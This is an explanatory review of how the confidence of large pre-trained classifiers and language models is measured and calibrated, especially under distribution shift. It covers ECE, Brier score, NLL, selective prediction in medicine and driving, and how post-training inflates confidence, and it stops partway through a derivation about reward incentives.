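# Post-hoc calibration of large pre-trained models under distribution shift, compared with retraining and Bayesian fine-tuning

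## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be calibrated?

A classifier, such as a program that reads chest X-rays or a language model that answers multiple-choice questions, usually gives its answer a probability, called its confidence. The model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the answers a calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are correct. If fewer are correct, the model is overconfident, and if more are correct, it is underconfident.

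Post-hoc calibration adjusts the output probabilities of a finished model without changing its weights (the numbers that training sets), so it takes little compute. Methods that change the model itself take more. Developers can retrain it, average several separately trained copies, or use the Bayesian approach, which replaces the single setting of the weights with a probability distribution over many settings. All of these methods have more difficulty under distribution shift, meaning any difference between the data used to build the model and the data it is used on. For example, a correction fitted to last year's patients may not work for this year's. Whether post-hoc calibration still works under such a shift, and how it compares with the other methods, depends first on what "calibrated" means and how people measure it.

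### Where the confidence comes from

Developers train most large models in two stages. In pre-training, they train a network on a very large general dataset, often without human labels. A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in ordinary text. In fine-tuning, they continue the training on a smaller dataset for one task. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this approach is appealing in medicine because labelled scans are expensive and features learned from a large dataset carry over to a small one.

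Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. They freeze a weight matrix $W$ and train only two smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, so the layer computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ is 4,096 × 8 and $A$ is 8 × 4,096, developers train only 65,536 numbers.

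The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any size and any sign, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. For $K$ classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The softmax function turns logits of 4, 2 and 1 into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the model predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.84. The softmax ensures that the probabilities are positive and add up to one, but not that 84% of the answers given with that confidence are right.

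A language model that writes free text has no single obvious measure of confidence, and researchers use three. The first is based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The model assigns each token a probability given the text before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. Since the product shrinks as answers grow longer, many researchers use the geometric mean instead. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71. The second measure is how often the answers agree when the model is asked the same question several times. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) gives the intuition that a confident model should produce stable answers, though a model can also be wrong the same way every time. The third is the number the model gives when prompted to state its confidence.

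These signals can disagree, and even a single signal can vary greatly with the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open language models on four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when measuring its token probabilities. Average token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it by asking for a guess and a probability. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 model-dataset combinations with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. A claim that a language model is overconfident is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which confidence signal was measured and after which prompt.

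### The definition and the four measures

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the formal definition that most later work uses. Let $Y$ be the true label, $\hat{Y}$ the model's answer and $\hat{P}$ its confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

This definition concerns only the class that the model picks. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) also describes a stricter version, in which every probability in the output has to match a frequency, including those of the classes the model didn't pick. Most experiments test the looser version, but a doctor who wants to know whether a predicted 10% chance of cancer is accurate needs the stricter one.

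Nobody can check the definition directly, because confidence is a continuous number and hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value. The usual way out is to sort $N$ predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence. Within each bin $B_m$ one compares the average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, with the share of correct answers, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

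$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Take a model that makes 100 predictions. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 51 of those are correct, which is 85%. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.65, and 24 are correct, which is 60%. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08.$$

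The numbers in the upper group are realistic. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six language models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, was right on 85% of the answers it rated 95.

Because of the absolute value, an ECE of 0.08 could equally come from a model that is too timid. Signed ECE drops the absolute value, and the bins then cancel out of the formula, leaving

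$$\text{signed ECE} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}.$$

In the example, the signed ECE is 0.83 − 0.75 = +0.08. This equals the unsigned ECE, so all of the error is overconfidence. The sign convention varies between papers, which can mislead anyone comparing them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) subtracts accuracy from confidence, as we do here, while *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) does the reverse, so a negative value means overconfidence. A signed ECE of zero doesn't establish that a model is calibrated, because overconfidence on some inputs can offset underconfidence on others. Seligmann and colleagues found that this seldom happens, because most models err in the same direction on nearly all predictions, but they still report both signed and unsigned ECE.

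The other two measures need no bins. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the predicted probabilities and what happened. With $K$ classes it is

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\hat{p}_k(x_i) - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\bigr)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y_i = k]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. It runs from 0 to 2. Many papers on language models use a simpler form, which treats each answer as right (1) or wrong (0) and averages the squared difference from the confidence. That one runs from 0 to 1, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

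Negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks only at the probability that the model gave to the true label:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(-\ln \hat{p}_{y_i}(x_i)\bigr).$$

Lower is better for both negative log-likelihood (NLL) and squared error, but they differ most on confident mistakes. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.05, the NLL for that case is 3.0, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, whereas the squared error is bounded.

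Both measures are proper scoring rules, which means that the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a known result about such rules: the expected score splits into a calibration error and the uncertainty that remains after the best possible correction of the model's outputs. The calibration error is therefore the improvement in expected score that this correction would bring. Temperature scaling is a simple attempt to achieve that improvement by dividing all logits by one fitted number.

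### What a low ECE can hide

Most papers report expected calibration error (ECE), which deserves some suspicion because it is biased. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) attributes the bias to the binning itself and to the limited number of predictions in each bin.

Binning can hide all of a model's miscalibration. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at confidence 0.92, all correct, and 50 at 0.98, of which 45 are correct. With ten bins of equal width, all 100 answers fall in the top bin. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the two groups fall in separate bins, each with a gap of 0.08 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.08.

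Real models show the same sensitivity in a milder form. Dai and Wang computed the ECE of GPT-5.2's stated confidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. From the same answers and confidence values, they got 0.082 with ten bins, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty, but 0.051 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers. This is partly because language models tend to state round numbers. For every model in the study, the three most frequent values made up at least 78% of all ratings, so most bins were nearly empty and moving a boundary slightly could shift many answers into another bin.

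A separate problem is that small samples inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 20 predictions at confidence 0.8, 16 will be correct on average, but 14 or 18 would not be unusual, and the expected gap between accuracy and confidence from chance alone is about 0.07. Since ECE uses absolute gaps, a surplus in one bin does not cancel a shortage in another. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times with 200 predictions each. They found that the standard ECE with fifteen bins was systematically too high, and that the bias is worst when calibration is perfect. A method that fixes calibration will therefore still appear to leave some error, and the measured difference between two good methods may be only noise.

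Better estimators exist. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of predictions, and Berta and colleagues use no bins. But *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) points out that no estimator can be guaranteed to recover the squared version of the error from finite data without some assumption about that data. A difference of 0.01 in ECE between two methods on a small test set is weak evidence that one is better calibrated than the other.

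Even an exact estimate of ECE would not show whether a model's confidence helps users decide which answers to check. A model that is right 75% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.75 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

### Calibration and ranking

The constant predictor lacks ranking, the ability to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. Ranking is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means no ranking ability, and 1 means perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving all of them would not change it.

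The 100 predictions from the earlier example show how the measures can disagree. The table compares the original model with one whose confidence is always the base rate of 0.75 and a corrected version whose confidence values, 0.85 and 0.60, match each group's accuracy. The Brier score and NLL here treat each answer as either right or wrong.

| Confidence values | ECE | Brier score | NLL | AUROC |
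|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.180 | 0.567 | 0.66 |
| Always 0.75 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.562 | 0.50 |
| Corrected: 0.85 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.173 | 0.523 | 0.66 |

ECE does not distinguish the useless constant predictor from the corrected model. Brier score and NLL both rank the corrected model first, but they rank the other two differently. The overconfident model has a better Brier score than the constant one because it separates good answers from bad. Its NLL is slightly worse, since nine mistakes at 0.95 confidence account for almost half of its total. Both rankings are valid because the metrics penalize confident errors differently, so reporting only one of them decides for readers how heavily those errors count.

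Discussions of calibration often blur the distinction between calibration and ranking. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) introduces the subject with two models that are both right 90% of the time, one of which flags its errors. Strictly speaking, flagging errors is ranking, and the paper later separates the two. Kim and Kang's experiment shows that ranking can improve with almost no change in calibration. When they changed the text before the answer, the average ECE of the token confidence went from 0.309 to 0.308, while its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757.

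Whether a model needs calibrated confidence or only a good ranking depends on how it is used. If a clinic sends the least confident tenth of its scans to a radiologist, the model only has to rank its predictions by how likely they are to be correct. But if the clinic sends every scan below 90% confidence and expects at most one in ten of the others to be wrong, 90% confidence has to mean a 90% chance of being correct.

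### When the data change

The probability in the formal definition is taken over a particular distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, so a model is calibrated only with respect to data from that distribution. The data available before deployment are called the source, and the shifted data encountered afterwards are called the target. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) classifies shifts by whether they change the inputs, $P(X)$, the class frequencies, $P(Y)$, or the way labels depend on inputs, $P(Y \mid X)$.

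Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. Abdelsamea and colleagues note that new scanners and new patient populations are common causes in medical imaging. Such a shift often breaks calibration even though the right diagnosis for any given image is unchanged, partly because the model learned the link between image and diagnosis only for the kinds of images it had seen. But calibration can break even on familiar images. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to scans from two machines, and is right on 90% of those from the first and 70% of those from the second. With equal numbers from each, it is calibrated. If the hospital retires the first machine, accuracy at that confidence drops to 70%, although neither the model nor the diseases have changed.

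Label shift is a change in how common each class is, while the classes themselves look the same. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) gives the example of pneumonia in the flu season, when cases surge but the symptoms do not change. To use invented figures, suppose a certain set of symptoms occurs in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with these symptoms has a 31% chance of having it, and a calibrated model predicts "no pneumonia" with a confidence of 0.69. If 30% of patients have pneumonia in the flu season, that chance rises to 63%, so the same prediction at the same confidence is right only 37% of the time.

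In conditional shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray, which might have been labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. This is the hardest of the three shifts to detect, because the new X-rays may look just like the old ones. If the distribution of inputs has not changed at all, unlabelled data cannot reveal the shift. Many authors call this concept shift, and Abdelsamea and colleagues use "conditional shift" for a change in $P(X \mid Y)$, the way each class looks.

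Shift also reveals a distinction that none of the four measures captures, between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge. A blurred X-ray may fit two diseases equally well, and more training examples would not settle which one the patient has. More examples would help if the image is clear but shows a disease that was rare or absent in training. ECE treats a confidence of 0.6 the same in both cases, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend declining to answer when the uncertainty is aleatoric, and fetching more information or training further when it is epistemic.

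Unfamiliar inputs mainly raise epistemic uncertainty. A softmax over a single set of weights doesn't represent this uncertainty separately, and will assign high probability to one class even for an image unlike anything in training. Bayesian model averaging is meant to address this weakness by averaging predictions over many weight settings that fit the training data. On unfamiliar inputs, those predictions should differ, as Seligmann and colleagues explain, and the averaged confidence should fall.

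## Why does overconfidence matter in safety-critical use?

Automated systems often use a model's confidence to decide whether to act on its prediction. For example, a hospital's software might file a scan as normal if the model is confident enough, and otherwise send it to a radiologist. This is called selective prediction. Cases below the confidence threshold go to a person or to a safe default, such as stopping a self-driving car. When the model is overconfident, some cases that need review pass the threshold and don't get it.

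### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose an error costs 20 units, a review costs 1, and reviewers always find the right answer. If the model is right with probability $p$, acting on its answer without review costs $20(1-p)$ on average. That is cheaper than a review when

$$20(1-p) < 1, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 0.95.$$

If an error costs $L$ and a review costs $r$, Chow's rule (1957) sets the confidence threshold for answering without review at $1 - r/L$. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the same rule with the cost of an error set to 1 and the cost of a review written as $c$. The system should then decline to answer whenever the highest class probability is at most $1-c$.

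Chow's rule requires the true probability that a prediction is correct, but the system has only the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, the system can use that confidence as the probability. With a loss of 20 for an error and 1 for a review, skipping review at a confidence of 0.97 then gives an average loss of 0.6, which is 0.4 less than reviewing the case. If the data shift and the model is right only 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.97, the average loss without review rises to 20 × 0.2 = 4. The system still skips the review because the model's confidence has not changed.

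Reviewers also make mistakes. If they are wrong with probability $e$, the expected loss from a review is $r + Le$, and the threshold falls to $1 - r/L - e$. If reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, the model should act alone when its confidence is above 0.90. The relevant error rate is the reviewers' rate on cases that are hard for the model. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people were more likely to accept an AI's recommendation when it came with a high confidence score. Their decisions did not improve, because the same cases were hard for both them and the AI.

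### When underconfidence is the costlier error

Underconfidence usually does less damage than overconfidence. If a model states 0.90 but is right 99% of the time, the system requests a review, with a loss of 1, when acting would have had an expected loss of 0.2. The unnecessary review therefore adds 0.8 to the expected loss. Such a review can never add more than 1, but skipping a necessary review can add up to 19.

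This reasoning assumes that the burden of each review doesn't depend on how many there are. That assumption fails when reviewers can't keep up, as happened in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before going ahead. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the slow responses added to congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo said it would give the cars more information about outages so they could proceed more decisively.

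Waymo does not attribute the requests to a confidence threshold, but any system that asks for help when unsure has the same weakness, because a distribution shift can make many cases unfamiliar at once and trigger many requests at the same time. A model that is too cautious makes more of them.

### Why shift is the dangerous case

Before deployment, developers can detect overconfidence by comparing the model's answers with known labels. After deployment, those labels arrive late or never. If the model classifies a scan as normal and misses a tumour, the error may surface years later at another hospital. Selective prediction adds to the problem because people review and label only the low-confidence cases, so the confident errors that cause the harm go unrecorded.

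A hospital can partly fix this by also reviewing a random sample of the cases the model handled alone. In a sample of 50, it would expect one or two errors if the model were right 97% of the time, and ten if accuracy had fallen to 80%. But this works only if the reviewer can determine the right answer soon, and some diagnoses need a biopsy or years of follow-up to confirm.

Distribution shift can also make models worse at choosing which cases to send for review. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) varied coverage, the share of cases a model answers, and compared accuracy on those cases with that of an ideal system that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. Their tests included photographs with increasing artificial corruption and tissue images from a hospital system outside the training data. As the shift grew stronger,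 the models fell further behind the ideal because the answers they accepted were no longer reliably the easy ones. *Beyond Accuracy* also reports calibration failures under shift in models that analyze satellite images.

### Evidence from driving scenes

Driving software often relies on semantic segmentation, which assigns each pixel of a camera image to a class such as road or pedestrian. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues tested models trained on Cityscapes, a set of daytime street scenes from 50 European cities in mostly good weather. The test scenes were from in and around Hyderabad and Bangalore, or had fog, rain, snow or darkness.

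Between Cityscapes and the bad-weather scenes, segmentation error roughly doubled for recent models and roughly tripled for older ones, while expected calibration error (ECE) rose about 40-fold for all of them. That ratio is so large partly because ECE on Cityscapes was small, and the study measured pixel predictions rather than driving decisions. Still, the recent models handled unfamiliar scenes much better than the older ones without being significantly better calibrated. They were also better at giving wrong answers lower confidence under strong shift, but worse at this on Cityscapes. Temperature scaling fitted on Cityscapes improved calibration overall, but ECE remained much higher on the shifted scenes than on Cityscapes.

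The problem persists in more recent work. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested models on images with corruptions such as noise, blur and artificial fog. Combining several models improved the segmentation but did not reliably correct the calibration.

### Evidence from medical language models

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. On the ordinary questions, GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, was slightly underconfident: its mean stated confidence was 0.81 and its accuracy was 0.83. Only 3.4% of its answers were wrong and had a stated confidence above 0.8.

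The researchers then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time. Its mean confidence fell to 0.69, which was far too small a drop, and confident errors rose to 18.6% of all answers. GPT-4o, an older model, chose the new option 38% of the time, but 43% of its answers were confident errors. Mistral-7B, a small open model, made confident errors on 76% of the questions.

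This shift is artificial, and the wording of the new option may have made the task harder than intended. All the clinical details remained, so a model that detected that the right answer was missing might not have described the problem as insufficient information. Even so, good calibration on ordinary exam questions did not carry over to questions without a right answer, and in real cases no list of options is guaranteed to include the right diagnosis. Warnings in the prompt did little to help. In a separate test with the original options, the strongest warning that details might be missing lowered GPT-5's mean confidence by only about 0.01.

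Patients are even less able than doctors to catch confident errors. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* evaluated several older language models on explaining radiology to patients. The models presented 88% of their most serious errors with high confidence, and their stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with accuracy.

### How people respond to stated confidence

In many clinics, a doctor would see the model's answer and make the final decision. But experiments show that doctors often follow bad advice, so overconfidence can still do harm.

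Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 Swedish primary-care doctors and medical students to diagnose 21 photographs of eardrums, first unaided and then with probability scores that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the scores, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 pictures and a wrong one for three. With the scores, accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on the 18 pictures and fell from 41% to 25% on the other three, but participants felt just as sure of their answers on those three as before. The size of the drop is uncertain because only three pictures had misleading scores, and they were hard to begin with.

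*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a more realistic test with a less clear result. An AI suggested diagnoses to physicians during simulated consultations. When its suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 cases, compared with 19 of 47 cases among physicians who could not see the suggestions. The difference could be due to chance.

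Unlike the previous two experiments, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) varied how confident the AI appeared. Its 301 participants judged how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. They overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' default explanations, and longer explanations raised their trust even when the answers were no better. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, participants estimated accuracy better and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Such wording helps only if the internal confidence is informative, which is doubtful under distribution shift.

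Other cues, such as apparent support from cited sources, can also make a wrong answer harder to reject. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, showed 46 dermatology physicians a language model's answers with cited sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random.

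People can learn to discount an overconfident model if they find out when it is wrong. In an experiment reported in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people saw an AI's answer to a visual puzzle along with its confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. The puzzle had no real answer, so the confidence was the only useful clue. Participants with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten of 50 rounds and 19% in the last ten. They learned the outcome immediately after every judgement, whereas a doctor may wait months to find out whether a model was right, or never find out. A doctor who had learned to trust a confidence of 0.97 would therefore have little reason to stop after a distribution shift.

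An overconfident model can also affect users' confidence in their own decisions. In a randomised experiment reported in *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that this confidence moved towards the AI's stated confidence. The effect could last after people stopped working with the AI, though immediate feedback weakened it. A human reviewer is therefore a less independent safeguard than the cost calculation assumes, at least if the reviewer sees the model's confidence before forming a view.

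### What calibration cannot promise

A model can be calibrated on average and still be unsafe for one group of patients. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 scans a confidence of 0.97, and is right on 99% of the 900 from adults but 79% of the 100 from children. It is right on 97% of all the scans, so it is perfectly calibrated on them overall. With the losses assumed earlier, acting without review has an expected loss of 0.2 for an adult's scan and 4.2 for a child's, but the system skips review for both because they have the same confidence.

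A model's calibration can vary between medical specialties. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six language models on 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Chance inflates ECE in samples this small, and comparing the best and worst of 20 specialties exaggerates the gap. Still, a hospital planning to use a model in one specialty should check its calibration in that specialty.

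A calibrated model may also rank its answers poorly by confidence, so selective prediction withholds many correct answers along with the wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.71, within the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that they found in published work on factual questions. To reduce the error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%.

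Post-hoc calibration does little about this because it mostly rescales confidence without changing which answers rank highest. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling greatly reduced ECE on an image benchmark but barely improved selective prediction at a given coverage. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports a similar limit for two open language models that were strongly overconfident on medical questions. One fitted temperature removed most of the calibration error, but selective prediction helped substantially only for the most accurate model. Rescaling still matters for a cost-based threshold because it changes which cases pass 0.95.

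Even if a model were calibrated for every group of patients, 10,000 unreviewed cases at a confidence of 0.97 would contain about 300 errors, and the confidence scores would not show which ones. Chow's rule leaves these cases unreviewed because reviewing all 10,000 would have a higher expected loss than the errors. A hospital that cannot accept these errors has to review more cases or find a more accurate model.

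## Are large pre-trained models overconfident?

Many large pre-trained models are overconfident, but not all. Overconfidence depends largely on what developers do to a model after pre-training. For language models, it also depends on which measure of confidence researchers use. The idea that bigger, more accurate networks are more overconfident comes from experiments published in 2017, and later work overturned part of it.

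### Image classifiers from 2017 to 2023

Guo and colleagues compared the image and text classifiers of their time with LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, LeNet had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.05. ResNet-110, a much more accurate 110-layer network, had an ECE of 0.165, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Most of the networks they tested had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10.

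Guo and colleagues varied one design choice at a time to look for causes of poor calibration. ECE rose when they added layers, widened them, or used batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network to make training easier. Strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept reducing ECE well past the point where accuracy was best. Developers had been using less weight decay than before, which may have improved accuracy but worsened calibration. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved causation, but *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) later reported the same link between large weights and poor calibration.

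In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), a team at Google tested 180 image models from 16 families on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The newest designs were the Vision Transformer, which applies an architecture built for language to images, and the MLP-Mixer. Both were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. Most models were still slightly overconfident, though some recent ones were underconfident. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated. For example, a large Vision Transformer had an ECE of 0.017 and misclassified 11.8% of images, while a smaller one had an ECE of 0.010 and misclassified 19.4%.

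To test calibration under distribution shift, the team used ImageNet photographs with blur, pixelation and other corruptions at five strengths. Calibration generally worsened as the corruption grew, but more slowly for Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers. At high strengths, the effect of size reversed, and the larger models in most families were better calibrated than the smaller ones. The families that were best calibrated on ordinary photographs were also best calibrated on natural shifts, such as drawings and sculptures of the same objects.

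More pre-training data did not explain the improvement. The team pre-trained one type of ResNet on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and after temperature scaling its ECE on ImageNet was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. They suspected that architecture mattered more, but mainly because they had ruled out model size and data. Small trends within a family also call for caution, since more accurate ResNets looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins used to compute ECE. The differences between families were more reliable because they also appeared in the Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL).

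Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues reached a different conclusion about data in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023). They fine-tuned 100 pre-trained image models on five smaller datasets and tested them on kinds of images left out of fine-tuning. One dataset, for instance, shows seven classes of objects in photos, art, cartoons and sketches. Larger models and larger pre-training datasets gave higher accuracy and lower ECE on the unfamiliar images.

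The two results may be compatible, because the Google team compared pre-training datasets on ordinary ImageNet photographs, whereas Naganuma and colleagues measured calibration under shift, where broad pre-training has more chance to help. Their results also cast some doubt on architecture as a general explanation, since MLP-Mixers, which were among the best models in the Google study, did not follow the trend of improving with size.

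### Language models before and after post-training

A base model is a language model that has only been pre-trained. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and give useful answers. In instruction tuning, they fine-tune it on example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they score the model's own answers based on people's preferences and train it to make high-scoring answers more likely.

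*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that early language models were often poorly calibrated when answering questions. Larger base models did much better. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They gave each model questions with lettered options and used the probability it assigned to each letter as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including MMLU. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

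This good calibration depended on the format. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. GPT-5 had a similar weakness years later on the altered medical exam questions.

Kadavath and colleagues also fine-tuned models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. After training on trivia, the largest models' predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions. On arithmetic, programming and story completion, their predictions were often poorly calibrated and mostly underconfident, so distribution shift does not always cause overconfidence.

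RLHF clearly damaged calibration. The probabilities that Anthropic's RLHF models gave to answer letters were badly miscalibrated, although dividing the logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. On a four-option question, this lowers a confidence of 0.99 to about 0.76 if the other three options are equally likely. Since the same divisor worked on all three tests, much of the damage seems to have been a general inflation of confidence.

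The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes the same pattern. On part of MMLU, the probabilities that the GPT-4 base model assigned to the answer letters closely matched its accuracy, but those of the post-trained model did not. The two versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exams, so post-training worsened the model's calibration with little effect on its accuracy.

Letter probabilities can't measure a model's confidence when it writes its own answer instead of choosing a lettered option. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the confidence. Across more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a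 sentence, whatever their size. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

The researchers also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base and instruction-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated. The third version, which had also been trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimization), was significantly worse. This suggests that preference training harms calibration more than instruction tuning does, though the comparison covers only one model.

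Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step on maths problems. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on school-level problems, but they were overconfident on harder, competition-level ones.

### Why post-training damages calibration

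Pre-training and instruction tuning both minimize NLL, which rewards accurate probabilities. To see how this works, suppose a question has two possible answers. The model gives its preferred answer with probability $c$, and that answer is right with probability $a$. The expected loss is

$$-a \ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c),$$

which is lowest when $c = a$. If the model's preferred answer is right 60% of the time but the model gives it 70% of the time, the loss is 0.696. Reducing $c$ to 0.6 lowers the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pre-training finds such improvements when they are easy to learn.

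An improvement is easy to learn only if the model can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed. A model can plausibly do this for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a hard maths problem whose answer it reaches only by working through the steps, which would explain why reasoning disrupts calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains, but they assumed that training finds the easy ones. In support, they trained small LoRA add-ons to predict models' answers to school maths problems, and found that the models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

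Training on rewards creates a different incentive. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the expected reward in the example is

$$ac + (1-a)(1-c).$$

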